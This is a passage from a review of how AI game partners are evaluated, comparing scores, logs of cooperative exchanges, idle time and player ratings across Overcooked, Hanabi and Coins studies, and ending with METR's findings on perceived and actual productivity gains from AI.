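In simulated games of Honor of Kings, Gao and colleagues found that when the agent's reward gave more weight to the human's goals, those goals were met more fully but the team won less often. They could shift the balance back toward winning by letting the agent help only when it estimated that the team was in a good enough position. They also warn that some human goals may be harmful, and that an agent that serves those goals well will do more damage.

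Counting the other person's interests directly can also leave the user worse off. When Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the empowerment of both the user and the bystander, the user earned significantly less reward. The bystander gained in 52% of the layouts where it had previously lost out, and saw no significant change in the rest. With two people on a team, someone has to decide how much each person's goals should count. Using a shared score settles this without consulting them, and it does least for a player who wants to take part but adds few points, like the volunteers who felt uncomfortable beside a very fast agent.

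## What records of play show about cooperation

Researchers can judge an AI partner by the game's log as well as by the team's score and the player's opinion. The log records every move, so in a cooking game they can count how often each player fetched onions, delivered soup or stood still.

In a study published in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in March 2026, Biswas and colleagues used logs to count how often one cook's work was useful to the other. They tested fictitious co-play, MEP, HSP and COLE, four agents that train with varied partners. The 36 players were university students, 23 of whom had never played Overcooked.

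### Counting useful exchanges

The researchers describe each action by the facts that must be true before a player can take it (its preconditions) and the facts it makes true (its effects). Two actions by different players form an *interdependence* if the first supplies something the second needs:

effects of the giver's action ⊆ preconditions of the receiver's later action

If one cook leaves an onion on the middle counter and the other picks it up a few seconds later, the second action depends on the first. The pair of actions is a *constructive interdependence*, or useful exchange, if it also passes two tests. The onion must end up in a finished soup, and it must not go round in a loop, which means that the giver doesn't get it back later in the same state and the receiver hasn't held it in that state before. An exchange that fails either test is non-constructive.

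Biswas and colleagues also count offers, meaning actions that set up something the partner could do next. Leaving the onion on the counter is an offer whether or not anyone takes it. This is a broad definition, because a player may put an onion down only to free their hands for a dish.

### One kitchen where cooks can work alone and one where they can't

People played with the agents in Counter Circuit, where either cook can do the whole job alone, and in Forced Coordination, where both cooks are needed. The table shows the averages per game.

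| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Useful exchanges | Human's offers unused | Forced Coordination: score | Useful exchanges | Human's offers unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious co-play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

In Counter Circuit, the agents left most of the human's offers unused, and the score correlated only weakly with the number of useful exchanges (r = 0.19). In Forced Coordination, the correlation was strong (r = 0.81). Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reasonable stand-in for cooperation only where the task requires both players.

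The layout of Forced Coordination almost guarantees the higher correlation. One cook has the onions and dishes, and the other has the pots and the serving counter, so every soup takes at least four exchanges, three for onions and one for a dish. COLE's teams averaged 56.9 points, or 2.84 soups at 20 points each. At four exchanges per soup, that makes 11.4, which matches the average number of useful exchanges in the table. The other three agents' averages fit the same rule to within 2%. In this kitchen, the number of useful exchanges is nearly proportional to the score, so it adds little information about how well the players worked together.

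The count of useful exchanges is more informative in Counter Circuit, but it depends on how much the team cooks. COLE's teams had the most exchanges and made the most soup. They had about 0.5 exchanges per soup, compared with 0.37 for MEP and 0.86 for fictitious co-play, which had the lowest score. Which agent appears most cooperative therefore depends on whether a researcher counts exchanges per game or per soup.

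Games between copies of the same agent show more clearly that equal scores can come from very different amounts of cooperation. In Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP each scored 120 when paired with themselves, but COLE's games had 10.2 useful exchanges and HSP's had 1.8. The two HSP cooks apparently each made soup almost alone.

Some of the published figures may be unreliable. The number of non-constructive exchanges between people and COLE in Counter Circuit is 3.29 in the 2025 version of the paper and 6.29 in the 2026 version. In both kitchens, the figures for MEP's useful exchanges are also the same whether it plays with a copy of itself or with a model of a human player. Its scores with the two partners differ, so one set of figures may be a copying error. Neither problem affects the main contrast between the two kitchens.

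### Why an agent leaves the onion on the counter

Biswas and colleagues tested whether the agents could respond to a partner who clearly wanted to cooperate. They wrote a scripted cook for Counter Circuit that only puts onions on the counter, leaving the agent to pick them up, cook them and serve the soup. COLE left 89% of the offered onions unused and averaged 0.6 useful exchanges, compared with 4.4 when both cooks followed the plan. MEP left 76% unused. HSP and fictitious co-play used none and delivered no soup. One cook can do everything in this kitchen, so merely ignoring the scripted cook should not have stopped these two agents from scoring. The scripted cook may have blocked their path or filled the counters they needed.

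The agents' training gives them little reason to rely on anyone. An agent that waits for onions scores nothing when its practice partner is a half-trained beginner, while one that fetches its own can score with almost any partner. Biswas and colleagues also point out that cooperation is hard to learn from scratch. Passing onions raises the score only if both cooks do their part, so early attempts mostly fail, and the agents settle into working alone before they discover the better plan.

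In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by changing both the practice partners and the task. They first trained a set of partners that adapt to fixed agents, then trained the final agent with them. In their version of Overcooked, the team chooses one of three salads without talking, and each salad needs an ingredient from both players, so a capable player can't make up for a partner who ignores them. In a trial with 25 people, the new agent completed more dishes successfully than its rivals, and players found it more responsive. It is unsurprising that these results agree, because an agent that doesn't respond to its partner's choice of salad also fails at the task.

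### Rewarding exchanges in training

Biswas and colleagues also added useful exchanges to the training reward:

reward = task reward + 0.3 × reward for useful exchanges

They trained fictitious co-play, MEP and HSP for five million steps with this reward, and again with the task reward alone. Useful exchanges rose throughout training with the new reward and hardly changed with the task reward alone. The agents earned about the same task reward either way, so they did not seem to deliver less soup in order to pass more onions.

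The researchers call the test preliminary, and it includes only training curves, not games with people. The bonus may also have been too small to draw an agent away from cooking. If each exchange counts as 1 and a soup earns 20 points, passing all three onions for a soup adds only 0.9. A larger bonus could encourage an agent to put every onion on the counter, even when the agent is next to the pot. Under the rule against loops, passing an onion back and forth earns no bonus, but passing it over the counter unnecessarily still does.

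### What the count leaves out

More passing does not always mean better teamwork. In Counter Circuit, passing an onion across the counter saves a long walk, but where the onions are close to the pot, passing them wastes time. Some players also like to work apart. In the target-catching game, when there were plenty of targets, most people who played with the agent that stayed out of their half of the arena preferred that agent. Many players in McDonald and Gonzalez's trial wanted their partner to concentrate on one kind of work, which may require very few exchanges, depending on the kitchen.

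A low count can have several causes. If a team delivers five soups without an exchange, a skilled player may have made all five while the agent stood in a corner, or the agent may have made three and the player two. Both teams score 100 and have a count of zero, but only the second agent helped. The count also leaves out cooperation that involves no object, such as stepping aside to let someone through, which matters a great deal to Overcooked players.

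The total doesn't show who helped whom, either. Fictitious co-play used only about 2% of people's offers in Counter Circuit but still averaged one useful exchange per game, so the human probably picked up what the agent had left. *Collab-Overcooked* (2025), a benchmark for language-model agents, measures the two roles separately. Its "initiating capability" is the share of necessary collaborations in which an agent's request moves the task forward, and its "responding capability" measures whether the agent responds correctly to a request.

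Biswas and colleagues did not test whether people prefer agents with higher counts. A trial could compare two agents that score equally well in Counter Circuit, one that takes onions from the counter and one that always fetches its own. If people want a partner who accepts their offers, players who leave onions on the counter should prefer the first agent more strongly than players who cook alone.

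### Share of the work

Researchers can also use the log to measure how much each player contributed. In the Overcooked trial reported in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, 23 people each played 20 rounds with the same agent. Their scores stayed roughly level, while those of 18 human pairs rose steadily. A researcher who saw only the scores might conclude that people who play with an AI learn nothing.

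The people playing with the agent delivered a growing share of the dishes. The researchers suggest that these players probably kept learning, but that their improvement did not show in the score because the agent could do most of the task alone. Here the agent made up for the human, the reverse of a skilled player making up for an idle agent. Deliveries are only part of the work, though, so a player could deliver every dish and still do less than the agent.

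*Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* compares a language agent's share of the work with players' opinions of it. The 68 players made burgers with four versions of the agent and ranked the versions. In one kitchen, the full agent scored 161 points on average and did 59% of the work. A version without the part that infers what the player is thinking scored 152 and did 62%, yet players ranked it slightly higher. The researchers suggest that people may prefer a partner who works more.

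The evidence for this is slim. The shares of work differ by three percentage points, with standard errors of two and three points. The preference totals, which give four points for a first place and one for a last, were 95 and 89 among 32 players. That gap would disappear if three players who had ranked the two agents next to each other swapped them. In the other kitchen, both versions did 62% of the work, and players preferred the one that scored higher.

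People may also dislike a partner that does too much. *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people were less satisfied with the working relationship when the team divided its tasks unequally. Similarly, people in the target-catching game preferred a smaller gap between their score and the AI's. The split people prefer probably depends on the job and how much of it they want to do themselves.

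### Idle time and players' opinions

*Coordination with Humans via Strategy Matching* (2022) gives the most detailed comparison of idle time with preference. Its agent, MESH, compares the player's recent moves with strategies learned from recorded human teams, then gives more weight to the strategies that predict those moves best. The other agent trained with a single model of human play. Each of 125 people played a one-minute round with each agent in five kitchens, rated how smoothly each team worked and chose the agent they preferred.

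| Kitchen | Soups with MESH | MESH's idle time | Time both were active | Rating of teamwork | Preferred agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | More | Less | More | Higher | No clear preference |
| Asymmetric Advantages | No clear difference | Less | More | Higher | No clear preference |
| Coordination Ring | No clear difference | Less | No clear difference | No clear difference | Rival |
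| Counter Circuit | No clear difference | Less | More | No clear difference | No clear preference |
| Forced Coordination | More | Less | More | Higher | MESH |

MESH spent less time idle than its rival in every kitchen, but players clearly preferred MESH in only one. The published test statistics imply that 86 of the 125 players chose it in Forced Coordination, while 79 chose the rival in Coordination Ring. The researchers suggest the differences between the agents were too subtle for players to notice. That could explain why opinion was divided in some kitchens, but not why players clearly preferred the rival in Coordination Ring.

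In a small loop like Coordination Ring, an agent that keeps moving may get in the way more often. Standing still can be the most helpful thing a partner does. The NestRL agents learned both to wait for their partners and to take the initiative. Idle time alone doesn't distinguish an agent that is waiting for its partner from one that is stuck.

In *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023) filmed a person and a robot working together and directly varied how long each was idle or waited for the other. About 50 people watched each set of three videos and rated eight statements about the team and the robot. Most ratings hardly changed. Of the 40 combinations of timing and statement, only one produced a Bayes factor above 10, the usual threshold for strong evidence. Viewers agreed more that the team "worked fluently together" when the person and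 the robot were active at the same time for 49% of the task instead of 28%.

There was also weaker evidence that viewers thought the team worked more fluently when the robot was idle less. But their ratings of the robot's trustworthiness and its contribution to the team's success were not clearly related to its idle time. These viewers were watching someone else's partner, so an idle robot made no extra work for them. A player who has to fetch the onions while the agent stands still may judge it more harshly.

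## How far ratings and choices can be trusted

Players' opinions of their partners also contain errors, so they are not necessarily a better measure than the game score, even if the score leaves out much of what players care about. These opinions may depend on pay or on who the previous partner was, and players may enjoy a partner that isn't helping them.

### A game in which partners can take from each other

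*Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) compared game score with players' impressions as predictors of preference, in three studies with 501 people. In their game, Coins, two players of different colours move around a small room and pick up coins by stepping on them. Coins in both colours appear at random. Each player has a separate score, so their interests partly conflict, unlike in Hanabi or Overcooked.

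| Coin picked up | First study: player who takes it | First study: other player | Later studies: player who takes it | Later studies: other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's own colour | +1 | 0 | +3 | +2 |
| Other player's colour | +1 | −2 | +3 | 0 |

In the first study, a player gains a point from any coin, but the pair does best if each player takes only coins of their own colour. If both take whatever is nearest, about half the coins add a point to the pair's total and the other half subtract one, leaving the total near zero.

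The researchers trained learned agents that differed in how selfish they were. Each agent's training reward was:

reward = own points × cos θ + other player's points × sin θ

The agent is rewarded only for its own points at θ = 0°, and equally for both players' points at θ = 45°. At 45°, taking the other player's coin is worth 0.71 × 1 − 0.71 × 2 = −0.71, so the agent learns to leave it alone. The researchers also made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing half its moves with random ones. This gave them four partners, each either selfish or considerate and either steady or clumsy.

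In the first study, 101 people each played 12 one-minute games, three with each agent. After every game, they rated how "warm", "well-intentioned", "competent" and "intelligent" their partner was. The first two ratings make up *warmth* and the other two make up *competence*, two dimensions psychologists use to describe how people judge strangers. Warmth concerns whether a stranger's aims fit with one's own, and competence concerns whether the stranger can achieve those aims. After every second game, players also said which of their last two partners they preferred.

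People rated the agents as the researchers had predicted. On what appears to be a scale from 0 to 4, considerate agents averaged 2.52 for warmth and selfish ones 0.75. Steady agents averaged 2.53 for competence and clumsy ones 2.00. The second study repeated the procedure with 99 people and the later payoffs.

### Impressions against score

To compare the predictors, McKee and colleagues fitted three models to the same preferences. The first used only the identities of the two agents the player was comparing, the second used the difference in the player's own score, and the third used the differences in warmth and competence. The table shows R², the share of the variation in preferences that each model explains. The third study used a different version of R², so its figures can be compared only with each other.

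| Study | People | Which agents | Player's score | Warmth and competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 101 | 0.362 | 0.363 | 0.436 |
| Second | 99 | 0.403 | 0.214 | 0.496 |
| Third | 301 | 0.188 | 0.101 | 0.242 |

Impressions predicted preferences best in every study. They also did better on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises a model for using more measures, so the advantage does not come simply from using two ratings instead of one score.

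Score still explained a good deal, especially in the first study. Each extra point a player scored with one partner over the other multiplied the odds of favouring that partner by 1.12, so a seven-point lead multiplied them by about 2.2. One extra point of warmth had roughly the same effect (2.23) in the impressions model. With all the measures in one model, score and warmth both still mattered. An increase of one standard deviation in warmth multiplied the odds by 3.02 in the first study and 5.56 in the second, while the same increase in score multiplied them by 2.13 and 1.50.

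The new payoffs may explain why score did worse in the second study. They add 2 points to both players' scores for every coin that either picks up. The average bonuses imply that players earned about 6 points per game in the first study and 28 in the second, which suggests that each pair picked up about 11 coins per game. Because coins appear at random, that number would typically vary by about three between games. In the second study, this luck alone could change a player's score by an extra six points, regardless of how the partner played. Each point was also worth only 2 cents instead of 10, so players had less reason to care about gaining or losing a point.

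The comparison also favours impressions in other ways. Players saw only the latest three coins collected, never a running total, so they could only estimate their score. As in the target-catching game, they rated their partners just before stating a preference, which makes the two answers more likely to agree. Warmth ratings in Coins also partly reflect the score, because a partner that keeps taking the player's coins lowers the player's score and seems badly intentioned.

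A better test would have other people watch recordings of the games and rate the partner's warmth, then use their ratings to predict the players' preferences. If those warmth ratings still predicted preferences better than score did, the reason could not be that players made their own ratings and preferences agree.

### Why players preferred a clumsy selfish partner

Players preferred both considerate agents to both selfish ones, and the clumsy selfish agent to the steady selfish one. In the first study, among partners who seemed equally warm, each extra point of competence reduced the odds of being the favourite by about 22%. McKee and colleagues had not expected this result, which they describe as a preference for incompetent agents.

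Players who cared only about their own score would make the same choice. In the first study, about half the coins a selfish partner takes are in the player's colour, and the player loses 2 points for each of those, or an average of 1 point for every coin the partner takes. If the steady agent takes eight coins and the clumsy one takes four, the player loses about 8 points with the steady agent and about 4 with the clumsy one, which also leaves more coins to collect.

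The later payoffs make this explanation less certain. A selfish partner now gives the player an average of 1 point per coin, because the player gets 2 points when the partner takes a coin of its own colour. But the player could have earned 3 points by reaching the coin first. A one-minute game has so few coins that most players could probably have reached many of those a clumsy partner missed.

Competence still slightly reduced preference after the researchers controlled for score. People may really dislike efficient partners, but one game's score is a noisy measure of how much a partner harms the player. The finding gives little reason to expect people to like clumsy partners in Overcooked, where a partner's mistakes lose both players points.

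Some players' comments suggest that they wanted more than points. One wrote of a considerate partner, "It made me feel bad so I tried not to take many points". If this is accurate, the player gave up money to treat a computer program fairly. Another player felt "anger and hatred" towards a selfish agent and complained that both could have gained by collecting their own colours.

### Choosing to play again or alone

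*Stated preference* is what people report liking, while *revealed preference* is what they choose when the choice has consequences. In the third study, each of the 301 players played one game with one of the four agents and rated it. They then learned there would be another game and chose whether to play it with the same partner or alone. The researchers set up the second game according to each player's choice.

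Warmth predicted this choice too. Each extra point of warmth multiplied the odds of keeping the partner by 2.10, and each extra point of score multiplied them by 1.06. Competence had no clear effect. McKee and colleagues conclude that the preferences people state correspond closely to the ones their choices reveal.

This evidence is encouraging but indirect. The same impressions predicted both kinds of preference, but in different people who answered different questions. In the first two studies, players compared two partners, and in the third they compared one partner with no partner. No player stated a preference between two partners and then had to choose between them, so the studies don't show how often people act on their stated preferences.

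A choice that affects a player's earnings can also reflect expected earnings as much as liking. If the same payoffs apply when playing alone, a player earns 3 points for every coin they reach. With a considerate partner, they earn 3 for each of their own coins and 2 for each coin the partner takes. The partner therefore raises the player's score when it picks up coins the player would have missed, and lowers it when it takes coins the player would have reached. A player might keep the partner because they expect more points, whether or not they enjoy its company. The same ambiguity applies to choosing a controllable partner for the last round of Overcooked.

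To separate how much players like a partner from how much they earn with it, the researchers could pay a fixed amount for the last game, or tell players the average earnings with each option. They could also raise the price of keeping a partner until players give it up. The average bonus for the whole third study was $1.25, so players had little money at stake when they chose.

### Two scales for rating a partner

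Most researchers write their own questions about AI partners, which makes results hard to compare between trials. Attig and colleagues developed two standard scales and tested them with 409 people: 94 Hanabi players, 182 people who corrected encyclopedia articles with a chatbot, and 133 electric-car drivers who used Tesla's trip planner. The drivers answered only the first scale, because the second covers being a team and the planner takes too little initiative for those questions to make sense.

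People use the *Perceived Cooperativity Scale* to rate how well a partner cooperated in one stretch of work. Its 14 statements cover, for example, whether the partner was dependable, made its goals clear, and took account of information the person shared. The *Teaming Perception Scale* has nine statements, three each about the team ("The agent and I were a team"), the person's own contribution ("I supported the agent") and the partner's contribution ("The agent supported me"). People rate their agreement from 1 to 6. Both scales also have versions for human partners, with only the word for the partner changed.

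To check reliability, Attig and colleagues used *Cronbach's alpha*, which is higher when people who agree with one statement on a scale also tend to agree with the others. If the answers vary by similar amounts, it depends on the number of statements, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The cooperativity scale had an average alpha of 0.93, which is excellent by the usual standards. With 14 statements, an average correlation of about 0.49 between them is enough to reach that value. The three statements about the team had an average alpha of 0.91, which requires an average correlation of about 0.77. The alpha for the three statements about people's own contribution was only 0.37 to 0.50 in Hanabi, so those answers were weakly correlated.

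A high alpha shows that people answer a set of questions consistently, but not that the questions measure what researchers want. Someone with a good general impression of a partner might agree with every statement. In Hanabi, the cooperativity scale and the statements about the team correlated at 0.76 to 0.83. For the rule-based agent, the correlation rises to about 0.9 after a rough correction for noise in both scales, so the two scales barely distinguish good cooperation from the feeling of being a team.

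The Hanabi players rated both AI agents and a human partner.

| Average rating (1–6) | Human | Piers (rule-based) | Rainbow (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| The team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

People rated Rainbow well below the human partner and Piers on everything except their own contribution, and they rated themselves as good teammates whoever they played with. Averaging all nine teaming statements therefore makes the gap between the agents look smaller, about 1 point instead of 1.6 for the team statements alone. The human partner and Piers did not differ significantly on that average.

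In Hanabi, cooperativity ratings correlated more strongly with competence (0.67 to 0.84) than with warmth (0.43 to 0.59), which differs from the pattern for preferences in Coins. A Hanabi player cannot gain at a partner's expense, so people may worry less about the partner's intentions and more about its mistakes. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because Attig and colleagues measured cooperativity, not preference.

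The scales include two statements about giving up one's own goals, and both worked badly in Hanabi. Answers to "I put aside my own goals in favor of the agent" had almost no relation to the rest of the scale, and players were unusually unsure how to answer the matching statement about the agent's goals. Attig and colleagues suggest that the statements may make little sense in a game where both players share one goal. Some players may also have taken "my own goals" to mean their plans for the next few cards. Researchers who want to know whether players had goals other than scoring points would do better to ask them what they were trying to achieve.

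Neither scale includes a question about wanting to play with the partner again, so researchers need to ask about preference separately. The study also does not compare the ratings with game scores, but Attig and colleagues recommend testing the scales against task performance and errors, which would show whether the ratings measure anything that a score does not.

### Problems common to most ratings

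Players may give the answers they think the experimenter wants. Even if they don't know which agent is which, they can guess from the questions what the researchers care about, for example after rating a partner's warmth 12 times. Players may also want to look good. In Hanabi, people who thought the learned agent less competent tended to rate their own contribution higher (a correlation of −0.36). They may actually have worked harder to make up for a poor partner, or they may have wanted to avoid blame for the failure.

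Choices that affect pay reduce this problem, because pleasing the experimenter then costs money. But tying pay to score also gives players a reason to prefer whichever partner earns them more points. That reason was strong in the first Coins study, where about three-quarters of players' pay depended on points (an average bonus of $7.43, on top of $2.50 for taking part). Score might predict preferences less well among people who play for fun. Even so, if paid players still prefer a partner for reasons unrelated to score, those reasons are probably not trivial.

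Varying the order of the partners keeps practice from favouring one of them, but players still judge each partner against the one before. An average partner can seem excellent after a terrible one. In the Hanabi trial by Attig and colleagues, players met both AI agents in the same session, which may have sharpened the contrast between them, and met the human partner in a separate session before or after. Giving each person a single partner, as in the third Coins study, avoids this contrast, but researchers can then only compare partners across different people.

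Players also form opinions quickly. In the first Coins study, their ratings of the same agent over three one-minute games were fairly consistent, with coefficients of 0.68 for "warm" and 0.57 for "competent" (1 is perfect consistency). This suggests that players can form an impression in a minute that lasts through a 22-minute session, though perhaps not much longer. A partner with unfamiliar but learnable habits will be at the greatest disadvantage in a short trial, which may partly explain Other-Play's result in the 2021 Hanabi comparison. Attig and colleagues acknowledge that none of their three studies followed a long-term partnership.

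The questions asked can also change the result. If the 2021 Hanabi experiment had included only the trust ratings after each game, without the direct comparison at the end, it would have missed most of the disagreement between score and opinion.

### Feeling helped and being helped

The strongest reason not to rely on liking alone is that people can misjudge how much an AI helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well and were allowed to use AI only on randomly chosen tasks. They estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%.

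That slowdown is out of date, but later work has not settled how well people judge the benefit. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the study, estimated that AI cut completion time by 18% for ten of the original developers and 4% for 47 new ones. The uncertainty range for each estimate included no change, and METR thought the true gains were probably larger. In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people using a newer AI model achieved in about 4.4 hours what those using an older one achieved in eight. Neither result shows whether people can tell how much they gain. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast, but the survey had no measured times to check this against. METR knew of only one study that had measured both perceived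 and actual gains in the same people, the 2025 experiment with 16 developers.

The best argument for considering preference is that people have to use a partner before it can help them, and liking it affects whether they do. In METR's later experiment, 30% to 50% of developers said they withheld some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. Players who dislike a game partner may likewise stop cooperating or choose to play alone, and then its high score with willing partners is of little use to them. But willingness to use an AI doesn't prove that it helps. In the 2025 study, developers could skip the AI whenever they expected it not to help, but tasks still took longer when AI was allowed.
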